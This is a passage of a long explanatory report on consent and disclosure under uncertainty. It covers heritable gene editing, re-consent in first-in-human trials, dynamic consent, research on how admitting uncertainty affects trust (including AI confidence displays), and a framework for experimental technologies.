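
Whichever reply is right, descendants have not consented to the edit, even if they cannot claim that it harmed them. The case for an edit therefore has to rest on its likely effects on the people who live with it, and on whether the parents had a safer choice.

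### Monitoring people who never enrolled

Researchers could learn about late effects only by following the children for decades. Shaw found a plan for ten physical examinations over 18 years in a supplementary consent form, but not in the main one. Parents can permit these examinations only until the child becomes an adult, before most of the evidence about fertility, diseases of middle age or the next generation could exist.

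Each descendant would have to agree to monitoring separately. If 70% of people agreed in each generation, researchers could follow only about a third of the lines of descent through three generations. Parents who promised lifelong monitoring would be making that promise for other people, unlike a pig-organ recipient, who binds only himself. Descendants also cannot agree to monitoring without learning about the edit, and some might prefer not to know. At most, a sponsor could reasonably promise to fund check-ups for any descendant who wants them.

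### A ban, a moratorium or a regulated path

Descendants will be no more able to consent in 2035 than they are now, so if that objection supports any restriction, it supports a permanent ban. Other arguments for a ban concern eugenics, inequality and pressure on parents. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the decision is too far-reaching to leave to individuals. In May 2025, a summit he helped organize called for a charter on emerging technologies and human dignity, according to Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025*.

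Supporters of a moratorium give reasons that could cease to apply. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) announced a joint call by three organizations representing the cell and gene therapy field. One of them, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025), cited the lack of safety evidence, the small number of uses and the absence of ethical consensus. The three repeated their position that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), in response to commercial claims that the technology was ready. Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026) made the case again in August 2026.

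These bodies have a stake in the matter, because a scandal over edited babies could turn the public against their own treatments. They also know the technology well. They estimate that the necessary safety research would take "much more than a decade", so the end of a ten-year moratorium would be a time to review the evidence rather than to start making heritable edits.

Others want rules under which editing could eventually proceed. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson have called for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises the embryo-editing company Preventive, would start with couples whose embryos would all inherit a serious disease. Good rules could prevent another consent form like He Jiankui's, but the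 first children would still face risks that nobody had observed in people.

Several companies are pursuing the technology. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Bootstrap Bio advertises an interest in genes for intelligence. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie then launched Origin Genomics. Origin says it focuses solely on research, and it promises to work only in the United States and under ethics-board oversight. Stein (2026) reported in September, in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, that Origin was testing its technology in cells.

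No country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing, Wits University reported in November 2026. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025 after criticism, and a national meeting in October 2026 reached no decision on whether to allow the practice. In the United States, a clause in the annual federal spending bills has stopped the FDA for about a decade from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The clause was still in force in April 2026, but it lapses if Congress stops renewing it.

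The Center for Genetics and Society reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal prohibitions. The usual argument for such laws is that seriously ill patients should be free to accept unknown risks to themselves. Parents who used such a law to edit an embryo would be accepting unknown risks for their child and that child's descendants.

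## When must consent be renewed as a study learns more?

In a first-in-human trial, researchers may learn something new with every dose, so the consent form can go out of date soon after participants sign it. Researchers can return to participants and ask for their consent again whenever they learn something new.

### The duty to report new findings

Under section 46.116(c)(5) of the Common Rule, a consent form must, when appropriate, promise that researchers will pass on significant new findings that "may relate to the subject's willingness to continue participation". The FDA has a parallel rule, according to Marshfield Research's *Reporting of New Findings to the IRB* (2015). SACHRP's *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020), a committee's advice to the US health secretary, says researchers must also keep this promise, although the Common Rule, read literally,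 requires only that the form make it.

The committee defined re-consent as a complete new consent process, with a full form that replaces the original. The American rules don't use the term. They require researchers to tell participants about significant new information, but don't define what counts as significant or how to tell them. The guidelines from CIOMS, an international council of medical science organizations, go further and require researchers to renew each participant's consent if new information could affect their willingness to continue. *Respecting Autonomy Over Time* (Wallace et al., 2015) found international policy on re-consent vague, with little specific guidance on procedure.

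Drug companies that want regulators in several countries to accept their results follow the International Council for Harmonisation's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026). The council adopted the main text in January 2025 and combined it with a second annex in June 2026. The main text took effect for trials in the European Union on 23 July 2025, according to Sidley's *International Council Finalizes Modernized Global Good Clinical Practice Guideline* (2025), and the US government announced it as guidance for industry that September (Federal Register, 2025).

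Under the guideline, investigators should promptly tell participants any new information that may be relevant to their willingness to continue, and should record both the conversation and the participant's decision. They should also assess whether the information requires re-consent, as an emerging safety concern might. The American rule does not explicitly require researchers to ask whether participants want to stay.

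### From the first report to the new form

Suppose a trial will enroll 30 people whose blood lacks a clotting protein. Fifteen will receive the protein in weekly injections for six months. The other 15 will receive a single infusion of a virus that carries the gene for the protein to the liver, which should then make the protein for years. Five people in each group have started treatment when a man in his fourth week of injections develops a blood clot in his lung, which he survives.

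Under the ICH guideline, the investigator immediately reports the clot to the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, and gives an opinion on whether the treatment caused it. The sponsor checks whether the reaction was expected by comparing it with the known effects listed in the file on the drug. If the reaction is serious, unexpected and possibly due to the drug, the sponsor sends regulators an expedited report without waiting for proof.

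The sponsor then reviews the evidence, which is thin. If 1 in 1,000 similar people has such a clot in an ordinary year, the chance of seeing one by coincidence among ten people in a month is only about 1 in 1,200. It is therefore reasonable to suspect the protein, especially as it helps blood to clot. But one case in ten people is compatible with a true risk from about 0.25% to 45%. In a trial that followed 10,000 people for a year, about ten would have had a clot anyway, so one more would be only weak evidence of a risk.

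Meanwhile, someone has to decide whether to give the next injections, because the guideline requires no automatic pause. The sponsor should act promptly on any immediate hazard. Staff normally need the ethics board's approval to depart from the protocol, but to remove such a hazard they may act first and report the departure afterwards. If anyone suspends the trial, the investigator should promptly inform the participants and arrange suitable treatment and follow-up.

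The other participants need to hear about the clot before their next dose, which may be tomorrow. A telephone call can reach them in time. A revised form a week later would have been too late for the men in the Rennes trial, who needed a warning before their sixth dose.

The new form comes last. It should clearly mark what has changed, and the ethics board should approve it before anyone uses it.

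### Letter, conversation or full re-consent?

The SACHRP committee proposed that ethics boards consider whether a reasonable person would find the new information important, how urgent it is, and what stage each participant has reached. Boards should then choose the least burdensome way to inform participants. A list published by HHS, the US health department, gives examples of information worth disclosing, including a new risk, a known risk that turns out to be more frequent or more severe, a smaller expected benefit, a newly approved alternative, and a discovery that the study drug could prevent a patient from having standard treatment later. Participants do not need to know, for example, that the trial has raised its upper age limit from 60 to 70.

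The committee turned these tests into a grid, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) now gives to its ethics boards in *Communicating New Information to Currently Enrolled Research Subjects* (2026). A minor change probably would not affect anyone's willingness to take part, a significant one might, and a major one probably would. The table shows the recommendations for news that is not urgent. In it, an addendum is a short sheet that describes only what is new.

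| Stage of the study | Minor change | Significant change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still recruiting | Recorded conversation | Signed addendum for current participants, full form for new ones | Full form for everyone |
| Recruitment over, treatment continuing | Recorded conversation | Signed addendum | Signed addendum |
| Treatment complete | Recorded conversation | Recorded conversation | Recorded conversation |

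If significant or major news is urgent, staff talk to participants first and collect any signatures afterwards. NIH also lists information letters as a method, though the grid does not assign them to any case. Sending a letter does not confirm that anyone has read it, so letters best suit news that nobody needs to act on soon.

Under the grid, current participants sign a full form after a major change if the trial is still recruiting, but only an addendum if recruitment has ended. This difference is hard to justify, because they need to know the same things in both cases. The addendum may well be better for them, since the new risk is easier to find on one page than in a long form they have read before. The committee itself warned against making people initial every page of a revised form after each minor change.

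The duty to share findings also has an exception for interim results, which neither participants nor researchers see in most trials. A participant may therefore unknowingly stay on the less effective treatment for months. Withholding these results is reasonable because early differences are often due to chance, and a trial could collapse if people left whenever one treatment seemed to be ahead. But a participant who has read the promise to share new findings could easily expect to hear interim results, so the consent form should explain that they won't be shared.

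### What each participant can still decide

In the clotting trial, the 20 people who have not had their first dose can still join or refuse. Some may have signed the old form, but that signature should no longer count, because they agreed without knowing about the clot. They can make a new decision with the full new form.

The four other people on weekly injections have a narrower choice because they cannot undo the doses they have had. They can refuse further injections and still stay in the study for check-ups, but without the injections their bleeding may return. *What do international ethics guidelines say*, a review of research guidelines, includes a rule that if stopping suddenly could endanger a patient who withdraws, the doctor must explain the danger and ask whether the patient will agree to continue treatment. In this trial, the doctor could discuss a return to the patient's previous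 medicine.

The five people who had the infusion no longer have a choice about the treatment, because their livers will go on making the protein whatever they sign. The news still helps them, because they can watch for breathlessness or a swollen leg, have extra scans, avoid other medicines that promote clotting, and ask about a drug to prevent clots. They can also decide whether to continue with follow-up, unless they have made the kind of binding promise some ethicists want from pig-organ recipients. If they leave, the investigator should still ensure they get medical care for trial-related harms, under the ICH guideline.

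The NIH grid would normally recommend only a recorded conversation for these five, since their treatment is complete. A footnote makes an exception for interventions that may never be complete, such as implanted devices, and lets the study team and the board decide whether to ask for a new signature. A gene that keeps working in the liver after the infusion fits this exception.

If staff do ask participants to sign a statement such as "I agree to continue in the study", the signature can only mean agreement to follow-up and to the use of further data. A person cannot authorize an infusion that has already happened, and nobody should later present the signature as acceptance of the clotting risk. If the researchers had known about the risk and left it out of the original consent, as the Philadelphia researchers left out the monkey deaths, the new signature would not repair that consent.

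Some protocols acknowledge part of this limit. *Protocol of an Exploratory Single-Arm Study to Evaluate the Safety and Immunogenicity*, which describes a COVID-19 booster trial, states that researchers may be unable to honour a withdrawal fully if a device in the body is hard to remove. Others promise re-consent without mentioning the limit. *A randomised open-label trial to assess outpatient induction of labour (HOMEIND)* commits investigators to providing a new leaflet and obtaining new consent if safety information significantly changes the balance of risk and benefit, but these are of little use to a woman who has already given birth.

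For one-time treatments, spacing out participants therefore protects them better than any later consent form. If the researchers had given all 15 infusions in the first week, 15 people instead of 5 would have learned of the clot too late. The original form should also state that researchers may later discover a harm and be unable to reverse the treatment.

### Dynamic consent

Even when new information could give participants a choice again, researchers have to find them first. Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic consent*, noted that ordinary re-consent is expensive and slow, and that many people drop out because researchers cannot locate them. This is especially hard for biobanks, which store samples and data for years of studies that nobody has planned yet. Biobanks often ask at the start for broad consent, which covers future uses in general.

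Dynamic consent lets participants receive news and change their choices over time, usually online. In the version Kaye and colleagues described, a participant might allow university research but refuse commercial use, ask for a message about each new project, and change these choices a year later. Software attaches the choices to the participant's data so that other researchers who receive the data know the limits. Participants can still give broad consent and hear nothing more if they prefer.

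The longest experience with dynamic consent comes from CHRIS, a health study in northern Italy that has used it since 2011. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that 13,393 people had joined by 2018, all of whom made their choices on a screen at the study centre. Only 22 of them had changed a choice by then. Half of those did so within about 18 days of consenting, but one change came more than five years after.

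Far fewer people use such a system when it is an optional extra. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (*Evaluation of CTRL*, 2023) offered an online platform to people in an Australian study of inherited heart conditions, and 91 of about 600 registered. Nobody changed a choice afterwards. Of the 58 who had asked to be told whenever researchers shared their data, 50 had received at least one notice, and none of them logged back in. Users and non-users did not differ in knowledge, trust or regret, but the sample was too small to compare them reliably.

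In *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026) report the choices of 18,212 people in a genetic screening project for couples. 23.5% set detailed preferences, and the rest gave broad consent. Most of those who skipped the preference questions had never opened the page they were on. When a different version of the software took people to the page automatically, 75 of 86 answered. All 132 people who had a staff member beside them also answered. These groups were small and not randomly chosen, but they suggest that low uptake is partly due to design.

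In the same project, 282 people changed their preferences. About 60% of the changes came within an hour of the first answer, and most of these were probably second thoughts in the same sitting. But 42 people made changes in the week after receiving their test results, and 43 did so after a notice that their choices would soon become final, so some people do reconsider when they have a reason to. The low numbers elsewhere could mean that participants were content or that they had forgotten about the platform, and it is not possible to tell which from these studies.

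All these choices concerned data, samples and test results. None of the studies tested whether dynamic consent helps people respond to a new harm in a drug trial. A platform could quickly send everyone in the clotting trial the same message, but 78% of the CTRL users whose visits researchers could track logged in only once, so trial staff would still need to telephone anyone due for an injection the next day.

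Even by telephone, researchers can't reach every participant. Xiong, Bonner and colleagues (2024), in *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform*, selected 99 Australians who had agreed to further contact after an earlier study. Staff reached 67 of them, 44 logged on to the new platform, and 22 registered for the trial advertised there. A drug trial should have closer contact with its participants, but it still needs up-to-date telephone numbers long after the last dose.

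### Fatigue, cost, exclusion and alarm

Critics fear that people who tire of repeated requests will agree without reading them. Kaye and colleagues replied that participants can choose how often to hear from researchers. In the CTRL study, over 90% of registered users finished the questions and nobody asked for less contact. This is weak reassurance, because the people most tired of requests may never have registered. Some participants value being asked again. In *A qualitative study of participants’ views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank*, the 24 people interviewed described re-consent as a way to renew their cooperation with researchers as well as a chance to leave. Fears of mass withdrawal also look exaggerated. *Ethical and social reflections on the proposed European Health Data Space* reports that two of its authors did not see high drop-out when they used dynamic consent in a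 population biobank.

The cost of a consent platform is harder to dismiss. Kaye and colleagues expected savings on recruitment and repeated contact to offset it in the long run, but they had no figures. After seeing how little people used CTRL, Haas and colleagues questioned how much anyone should invest in such systems. *Points of contention*, a study of research with stored tissue and data, found that researchers tended to weigh the cost of ordinary re-consent against the benefit of the research, while ethics committees considered the benefit only after deciding that re-consent was impractical. On either approach, cost is a poor reason to withhold a safety warning from people who are still taking a drug.

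An online system can also exclude people without internet access or those who find the system difficult to use. Older participants in CHRIS found the platform harder to use, so the researchers let people change their choices by telephone and provided information on paper. *‘CTRL’*, an earlier description of the Australian platform, reports that researchers offered it alongside paper consent. People who registered for CTRL did not differ in age or education from those who did not register, but the researchers had no reliable data on ethnicity.

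Alvaro, Müller and colleagues (2025) warned in *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* that early reports of inconclusive risks can cause needless anxiety or lead patients to stop a drug that is keeping them alive. This is a good reason to check a report quickly and explain it in person, but a much weaker reason to withhold it when the next dose could cause the same injury. The doctor in the clotting trial can tell the other patients that one person has had a clot, that nobody yet knows whether the protein caused it, and that they should not change their treatment before discussing the risk of bleeding.

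## Does admitting uncertainty cost trust or understanding?

A doctor who tells patients that nobody knows whether the protein caused the clot may also worry about seeming incompetent. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, but most were about statistics or vaccines, and hardly any were about the risks of a first-in-human dose.

### What is uncertain, and how people say it

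The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* distinguishes direct uncertainty about a fact, number or hypothesis from indirect uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind it. Consent to research adds a third kind, because the list of possible outcomes may be incomplete. All three arise in the clotting trial.

| What is uncertain | In the clotting trial | How a doctor might say it |
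|---|---|---|
| A fact | Whether the protein caused the clot | "It may have caused it." |
| A number | How often the injections lead to clots | "Somewhere between 0.25% and 45%." |
| The quality of the evidence | One clot among ten people, after a few weeks | "This is weak evidence." |
| The list of outcomes | Whether there are harms nobody has thought of | "There may be others. We do not know." |

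Researchers can express uncertainty about a number as a range, and sometimes uncertainty about a fact as a probability. When a list may be missing entries, they have to describe the uncertainty in words, which has worked less well than giving ranges in experiments.

### Ranges and words

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiments. In one, people read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed. Some also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

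In four online experiments with 4,249 people, adding a range to a number lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and stating explicitly in words that it was uncertain lowered trust by 0.55. If one reader were chosen at random from each group, the reader who saw the number alone would trust it more than the reader who saw the range about 54% of the time, and more than the reader who saw the verbal statement about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the source of the number, while the verbal statement lowered it by 0.21 standard deviations.

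The team then ran a test in a real article on the BBC News website, with 1,531 readers. Those who saw unemployment given as 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians no less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), a later survey experiment with 10,519 people, found that giving a range around COVID-19 statistics slightly lowered trust in the number but did not change trust in the source.

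The comparison between ranges and words is slightly unfair because the ranges gave readers more information. Readers who saw the unemployment range could see that the estimate was probably within 5% of the truth, whereas those who saw "somewhat higher or lower" had to guess how far off it might be, so they had good reason to trust it less. Lower trust in an uncertain number can also be a sign of understanding. Readers who saw only the word "estimated" kept their trust, but they didn't see the number as any more uncertain than readers of the plain figure did.

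Readers who saw a range understood that the number was uncertain, but not how uncertain. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, readers considered the number about equally uncertain. A range may also confuse some people. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes focus groups on breast screening in which a confidence interval confused women in the less-educated groups and lowered their trust, while women in the more-educated groups generally wanted patients to see it.

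### What the newer studies add

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 experiments and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three had null results, and the conclusion held in the seven studies without major design flaws. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, covered 43 articles and found that admitting the limits of knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations.

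Disagreement between experts does more damage than admitting uncertainty. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 48 experiments and traced most of the harm to disagreement. In one of the experiments reported in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, people rated sources about half a standard deviation less credible when the sources' information on a medicine conflicted than when it was ambiguous. A trial doctor and a family doctor who give a patient different accounts may therefore lose more trust than either would by saying "I don't know".

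An average effect near zero can also result from opposite reactions that cancel out. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, asked about 600 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Each person then read that the vaccines either were or were not linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis. Some were also told that the evidence was uncertain. This statement lowered people's trust in the information and its source when the evidence matched what they already believed, and raised it when the evidence contradicted their beliefs. The same happened in a second experiment on extreme weather, with 1,001 people.

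Many patients in phase I cancer trials expect the drug to help them. If this finding carries over to them, they will trust a doctor less for adding doubts to an encouraging result and more for adding them to a discouraging one. Doctors who judge their candour by how patients respond could then drift towards hedging only the bad news.

Most of this research was done in conditions unlike those in a clinic. *How to reliably report uncertain data* (KFi, 2026) reports that 27 of the 28 experiments in the 2026 meta-analysis used fictitious texts, and almost all measured trust immediately after people had read them. A participant in a real trial may hear "we do not know yet" from the same doctor for months. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) reports no known research on whether repeating such messages changes trust.

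### Aversion to unknown odds

People may trust a doctor who admits uncertainty and still refuse the drug. Decision theorists call missing, unreliable or conflicting information about probabilities "ambiguity", and many people avoid it. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people choose to draw from the first urn whether the prize is for red or for black. They can't believe that the second urn has both fewer red balls and fewer black balls than the first, so they must be avoiding the unknown odds.

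Paul Han, an American physician, has studied this aversion in medicine. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2018. People in Spain read a message, supposedly from the director of the health ministry, about an imaginary outbreak of H7N3 flu and a vaccine against it. The message used confident language, uncertain language, or uncertain language with a reminder that nobody has perfect knowledge of health risks. Uncertain language lowered trust in the ministry, with or without the reminder.

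In a newer experiment, *Navigating doubt* (2026), uncertainty about a new medicine made people think it less effective and made them less willing to take it. The reason for the uncertainty made no difference. This reluctance may be sensible. Ellsberg's two urns are equally good bets for someone who knows nothing more about them, but a new medicine with limited evidence may be a worse bet than an old one, since most new drugs fail in trials.

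Patients can also welcome ambiguity. *Cause or Effect?*, an interview study of cancer patients, found that some stressed how unreliable their prognosis was, which left room for a better outcome. A patient with no other treatment left might likewise prefer a drug with unknown odds to a known, very poor outlook. Telling such a patient "we do not know" may not discourage them, and could even feed unrealistic hope.

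### Testing a plain "we do not know"

Almost all these experiments concern outcomes that researchers can already name. Unemployment is a defined quantity with an error bar, and even the question about Bell's palsy concerned one specified harm. Such topics are easy to test because an experimenter can show the same figure with and without a range and change nothing else. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, noted how little researchers knew about the effects of uncertainty over the quality of evidence. Researchers know even less about how readers react to harms that nobody has named.

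A few studies come closer. Gretton and Mastroianni describe experiments in which scientists pointed out the limitations of their own cancer research. College students trusted these scientists more than scientists who hardly mentioned limitations, but shoppers in a later replication did not. In a German study, a scientist called his own estimate of how many people get long COVID "of limited significance", and readers trusted him less, though their ratings of his competence and integrity did not change. They may have trusted him less because they believed what he said about his estimate.

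*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) tested the closest thing to a warning about unlisted outcomes. In November 2020, 328 British adults read an imaginary announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. One version gave the vaccine's effectiveness as 60%. The other gave a range of 50% to 70%, explained that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and added that there might be "some things we don't know yet about the vaccine". Trust and willingness to be vaccinated were practically the same in both groups.

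This is mildly encouraging, but the admission of ignorance came with a range, a reason and a recommendation, so its separate effect is unknown. Batteux and colleagues thought an earlier pandemic experiment had found lower trust and willingness because its messages were vaguer, such as "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be".

Admitting uncertainty can do harm when the evidence doesn't warrant it. Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, but in 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to state that studies had not ruled one out. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), by Robert Böhm and colleagues, compared the effects of the old and new texts in an experiment. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, 2,989 American adults read the old text, the new text or neither. Those who read the new text thought vaccines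 were riskier, were less willing to have them and trusted the CDC less.

The new text also alleged that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. That accusation could lower trust by itself, and the experiment did not separate its effect from that of the uncertainty. But "not ruled out" is also misleading, because no number of studies can completely rule out a small effect. The phrase is as true of a question that scientists have studied for decades as of one they have never examined. The standard sentence about unforeseeable risks has the same fault. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reports that the researchers want communicators to express uncertainty in proportion to the evidence and are not arguing against openness.

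None of these experiments separately tests the most important warning before a first dose, that the drug may cause harms nobody has thought of. Researchers could test it by giving people the same list of risks alone, with the standard warning, or with an account of how few people have taken the drug and which studies are missing. They should then ask readers how complete they think the list is and whether they trust its source.

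### If honesty lowers uptake

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested open and vague messages about vaccines on more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Openness about a vaccine's negative features lowered acceptance but raised trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance either, and it lowered trust and encouraged belief in conspiracy theories.

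The best argument for not admitting uncertainty is that doing so can lead to deaths. Suppose a leaflet that is frank about uncertainty reduces vaccination from 80% to 75% in a city of a million people, and the vaccine saves 1 in every 1,000 who take it. About 50 more people then die, and greater trust in the health department among the survivors hardly makes up for that. Magda Osman and colleagues have argued that the drive for transparency about scientific uncertainty "does more harm than good". Opponents of a policy can exploit any admitted doubt, as the tobacco industry did. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, also found that expressing uncertainty reduced the spread of science posts, so more of what circulates comes from people who express no doubts.

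Defenders of openness can reply that this calculation holds only if the reassuring message works, and Petersen and colleagues' vague one did not. They can add that trust affects what people do next time. In the second half of Batteux and colleagues' experiment, participants learned that the vaccine was only about 40% effective. Trust fell in both groups, but further among those who had heard the confident announcement, who ended up 0.34 standard deviations below the others. Part of the difference may be due to accuracy, since 40% is closer to "50% to 70%" than to a flat 60%. *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion from an experiment with 800 people, in which a health authority first denied that a vaccine was linked to heart inflammation. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) recounts that trust also waned in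 the real pandemic when the evidence shifted after officials had overstated their confidence.

The most important reply is that the decision belongs to the person whose body it affects. An official may recommend a vaccine firmly and present its benefits first, but hiding a known drawback takes the decision away from people who would have refused had they known about it.

The argument that sounding certain saves lives hardly applies to research, because it depends on knowing that people will be better off if they say yes, and nobody knows that before a first dose. If an honest account halves the number of volunteers, the trial will take longer and future patients may have to wait, which is a real harm. But the people who declined have lost no proven benefit, and those who joined had a better idea of what they were accepting. If investigators can recruit only by sounding surer than they are,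 the consent they get is not valid.

### When an AI system expresses doubt

Chatbots answer medical and other questions fluently even when they are wrong, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that a confident tone leads users to overestimate their reliability. Developers can make a system display its confidence or begin an answer with "I'm not sure, but". Whether this helps depends on whether users then reject the wrong answers or the correct ones.

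Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Users who always follow it also get 70 right. If expressions of doubt lead them to reject 10 of its wrong answers and 10 of its right ones, they rely on it less but still score 70. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which several interventions similarly reduced over-reliance without making reliance more appropriate.

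In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, with answers written in advance by an AI model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the reasoning, or shading on words the model was less sure of. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

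| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | No significant change | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 67% | 32% | 65% |
| Individual words | 73% | No significant change | 65% |

No display reliably helped people answer correctly, because the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, and the increase was about as large for wrong answers (from 52% to 57%) as for right ones (from 83% to 89%). Scores for each reasoning step left agreement unchanged but greatly reduced checking. Perhaps these scores looked so thorough that people felt the checking was already done.

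The model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and Villavicencio and colleagues suspected that overconfident scores were part of the problem. Better scores would help only up to a point. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* explains that a display can match users' trust to a system's accuracy without improving their decisions, because they can't tell which answers at a given level of confidence are wrong. Someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question should still accept an answer with a 70% chance of being right. The score can improve the result only if it prompts them to check, so the fall in checking is especially worrying.

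Plain words may work better here than they did with statistics. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but" had less effect. Such wording helps users if it appears mainly on wrong answers, because they then trust those answers less, but it could not help them choose between answers if it appeared on every one.

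Showing an AI system's uncertainty does not always lower users' trust in it. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, pharmacists used an AI aid that identified pills. By the end, those who saw a plot of its uncertainty trusted it about 0.68 standard deviations more than those who did not. This is weak evidence because the study had about 30 participants and used a one-sided test. Average trust over the whole experiment did not differ significantly between the groups.

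It is harder to learn what happens outside experiments. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines real conversations with chatbots, notes that the records show what users type next but usually not what they believe or decide. A user who reads "I'm not sure" and types nothing more may have accepted the answer or gone to ask a pharmacist.

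## What would honest disclosure of an AI's unknown consequences contain?

A company that lets an AI system buy its supplies for a year needs a broader warning than a chatbot's "I'm not sure", which covers only one answer. The orders will have consequences that nobody can list beforehand, and some will affect suppliers, staff and customers who had no say in the decision.

### New technology as a social experiment

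In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little operating experience with it to judge its social benefits and risks. He thought Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer, was experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. When he wrote, engineers had run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years but had very little experience of storing the waste, which must be kept safe for up to 10,000 years. Similarly, people have used chatbots to answer questions for several years but have much less experience of AI agents that run part of a business.

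Better prediction helps only up to a point. In 1980, David Collingridge called this difficulty the dilemma of control. People can still change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what it will do to society. By the time they know, it is often too entrenched to change. Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and adjusting. This makes the first users and the people around them subjects in an experiment, even if nobody calls it that.

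Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, proposed informed consent as the main test of such experiments. If engineers could not identify the people affected, a group with similar interests and a similar exposure to the risk could consent for them. Van de Poel rejects this for three reasons:

- Nobody can draw up a complete list of the people a new technology will affect.
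- If each of them had to consent, any one person could veto a technology that greatly benefits everyone else. A representative group that needs unanimity has the same problem, and a majority vote is no longer clearly consent.
- The information that a rational person would want may not exist.

Van de Poel contrasts this lack of information with medicine, where doctors usually know at least the possible effects. That may be true of most trials, but it wasn't true of the London trial of TGN1412. People can also validly accept a risk of unknown size if someone honestly tells them that its size is unknown. His other two objections are stronger, because more information would not remove them. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant, for example, can't opt out of the risk of an explosion the way a shopper can refuse a sunscreen that contains nanoparticles.

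Van de Poel proposes 16 conditions in place of individual consent. To derive them, he sorted the articles of the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule's approval criteria under the principles of bioethics, then adapted them to technology.

| Principle | Conditions, in brief |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor risks and protect privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine resilience |
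| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform the subjects; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let subjects influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Protect vulnerable people; share benefits and hazards fairly; make harm reversible or else compensate for it |

Democratic approval removes the individual veto, and several of the other conditions protect people whom the majority might sacrifice. Van de Poel does not require the expected benefits to outweigh the risks, because nobody can calculate this when some of the risks are unknown. He also says that the conditions are not a checklist and that stronger moral reasons can override them. This is sensible for a general framework, but it means a company could fail several conditions and still argue that its launch was acceptable.

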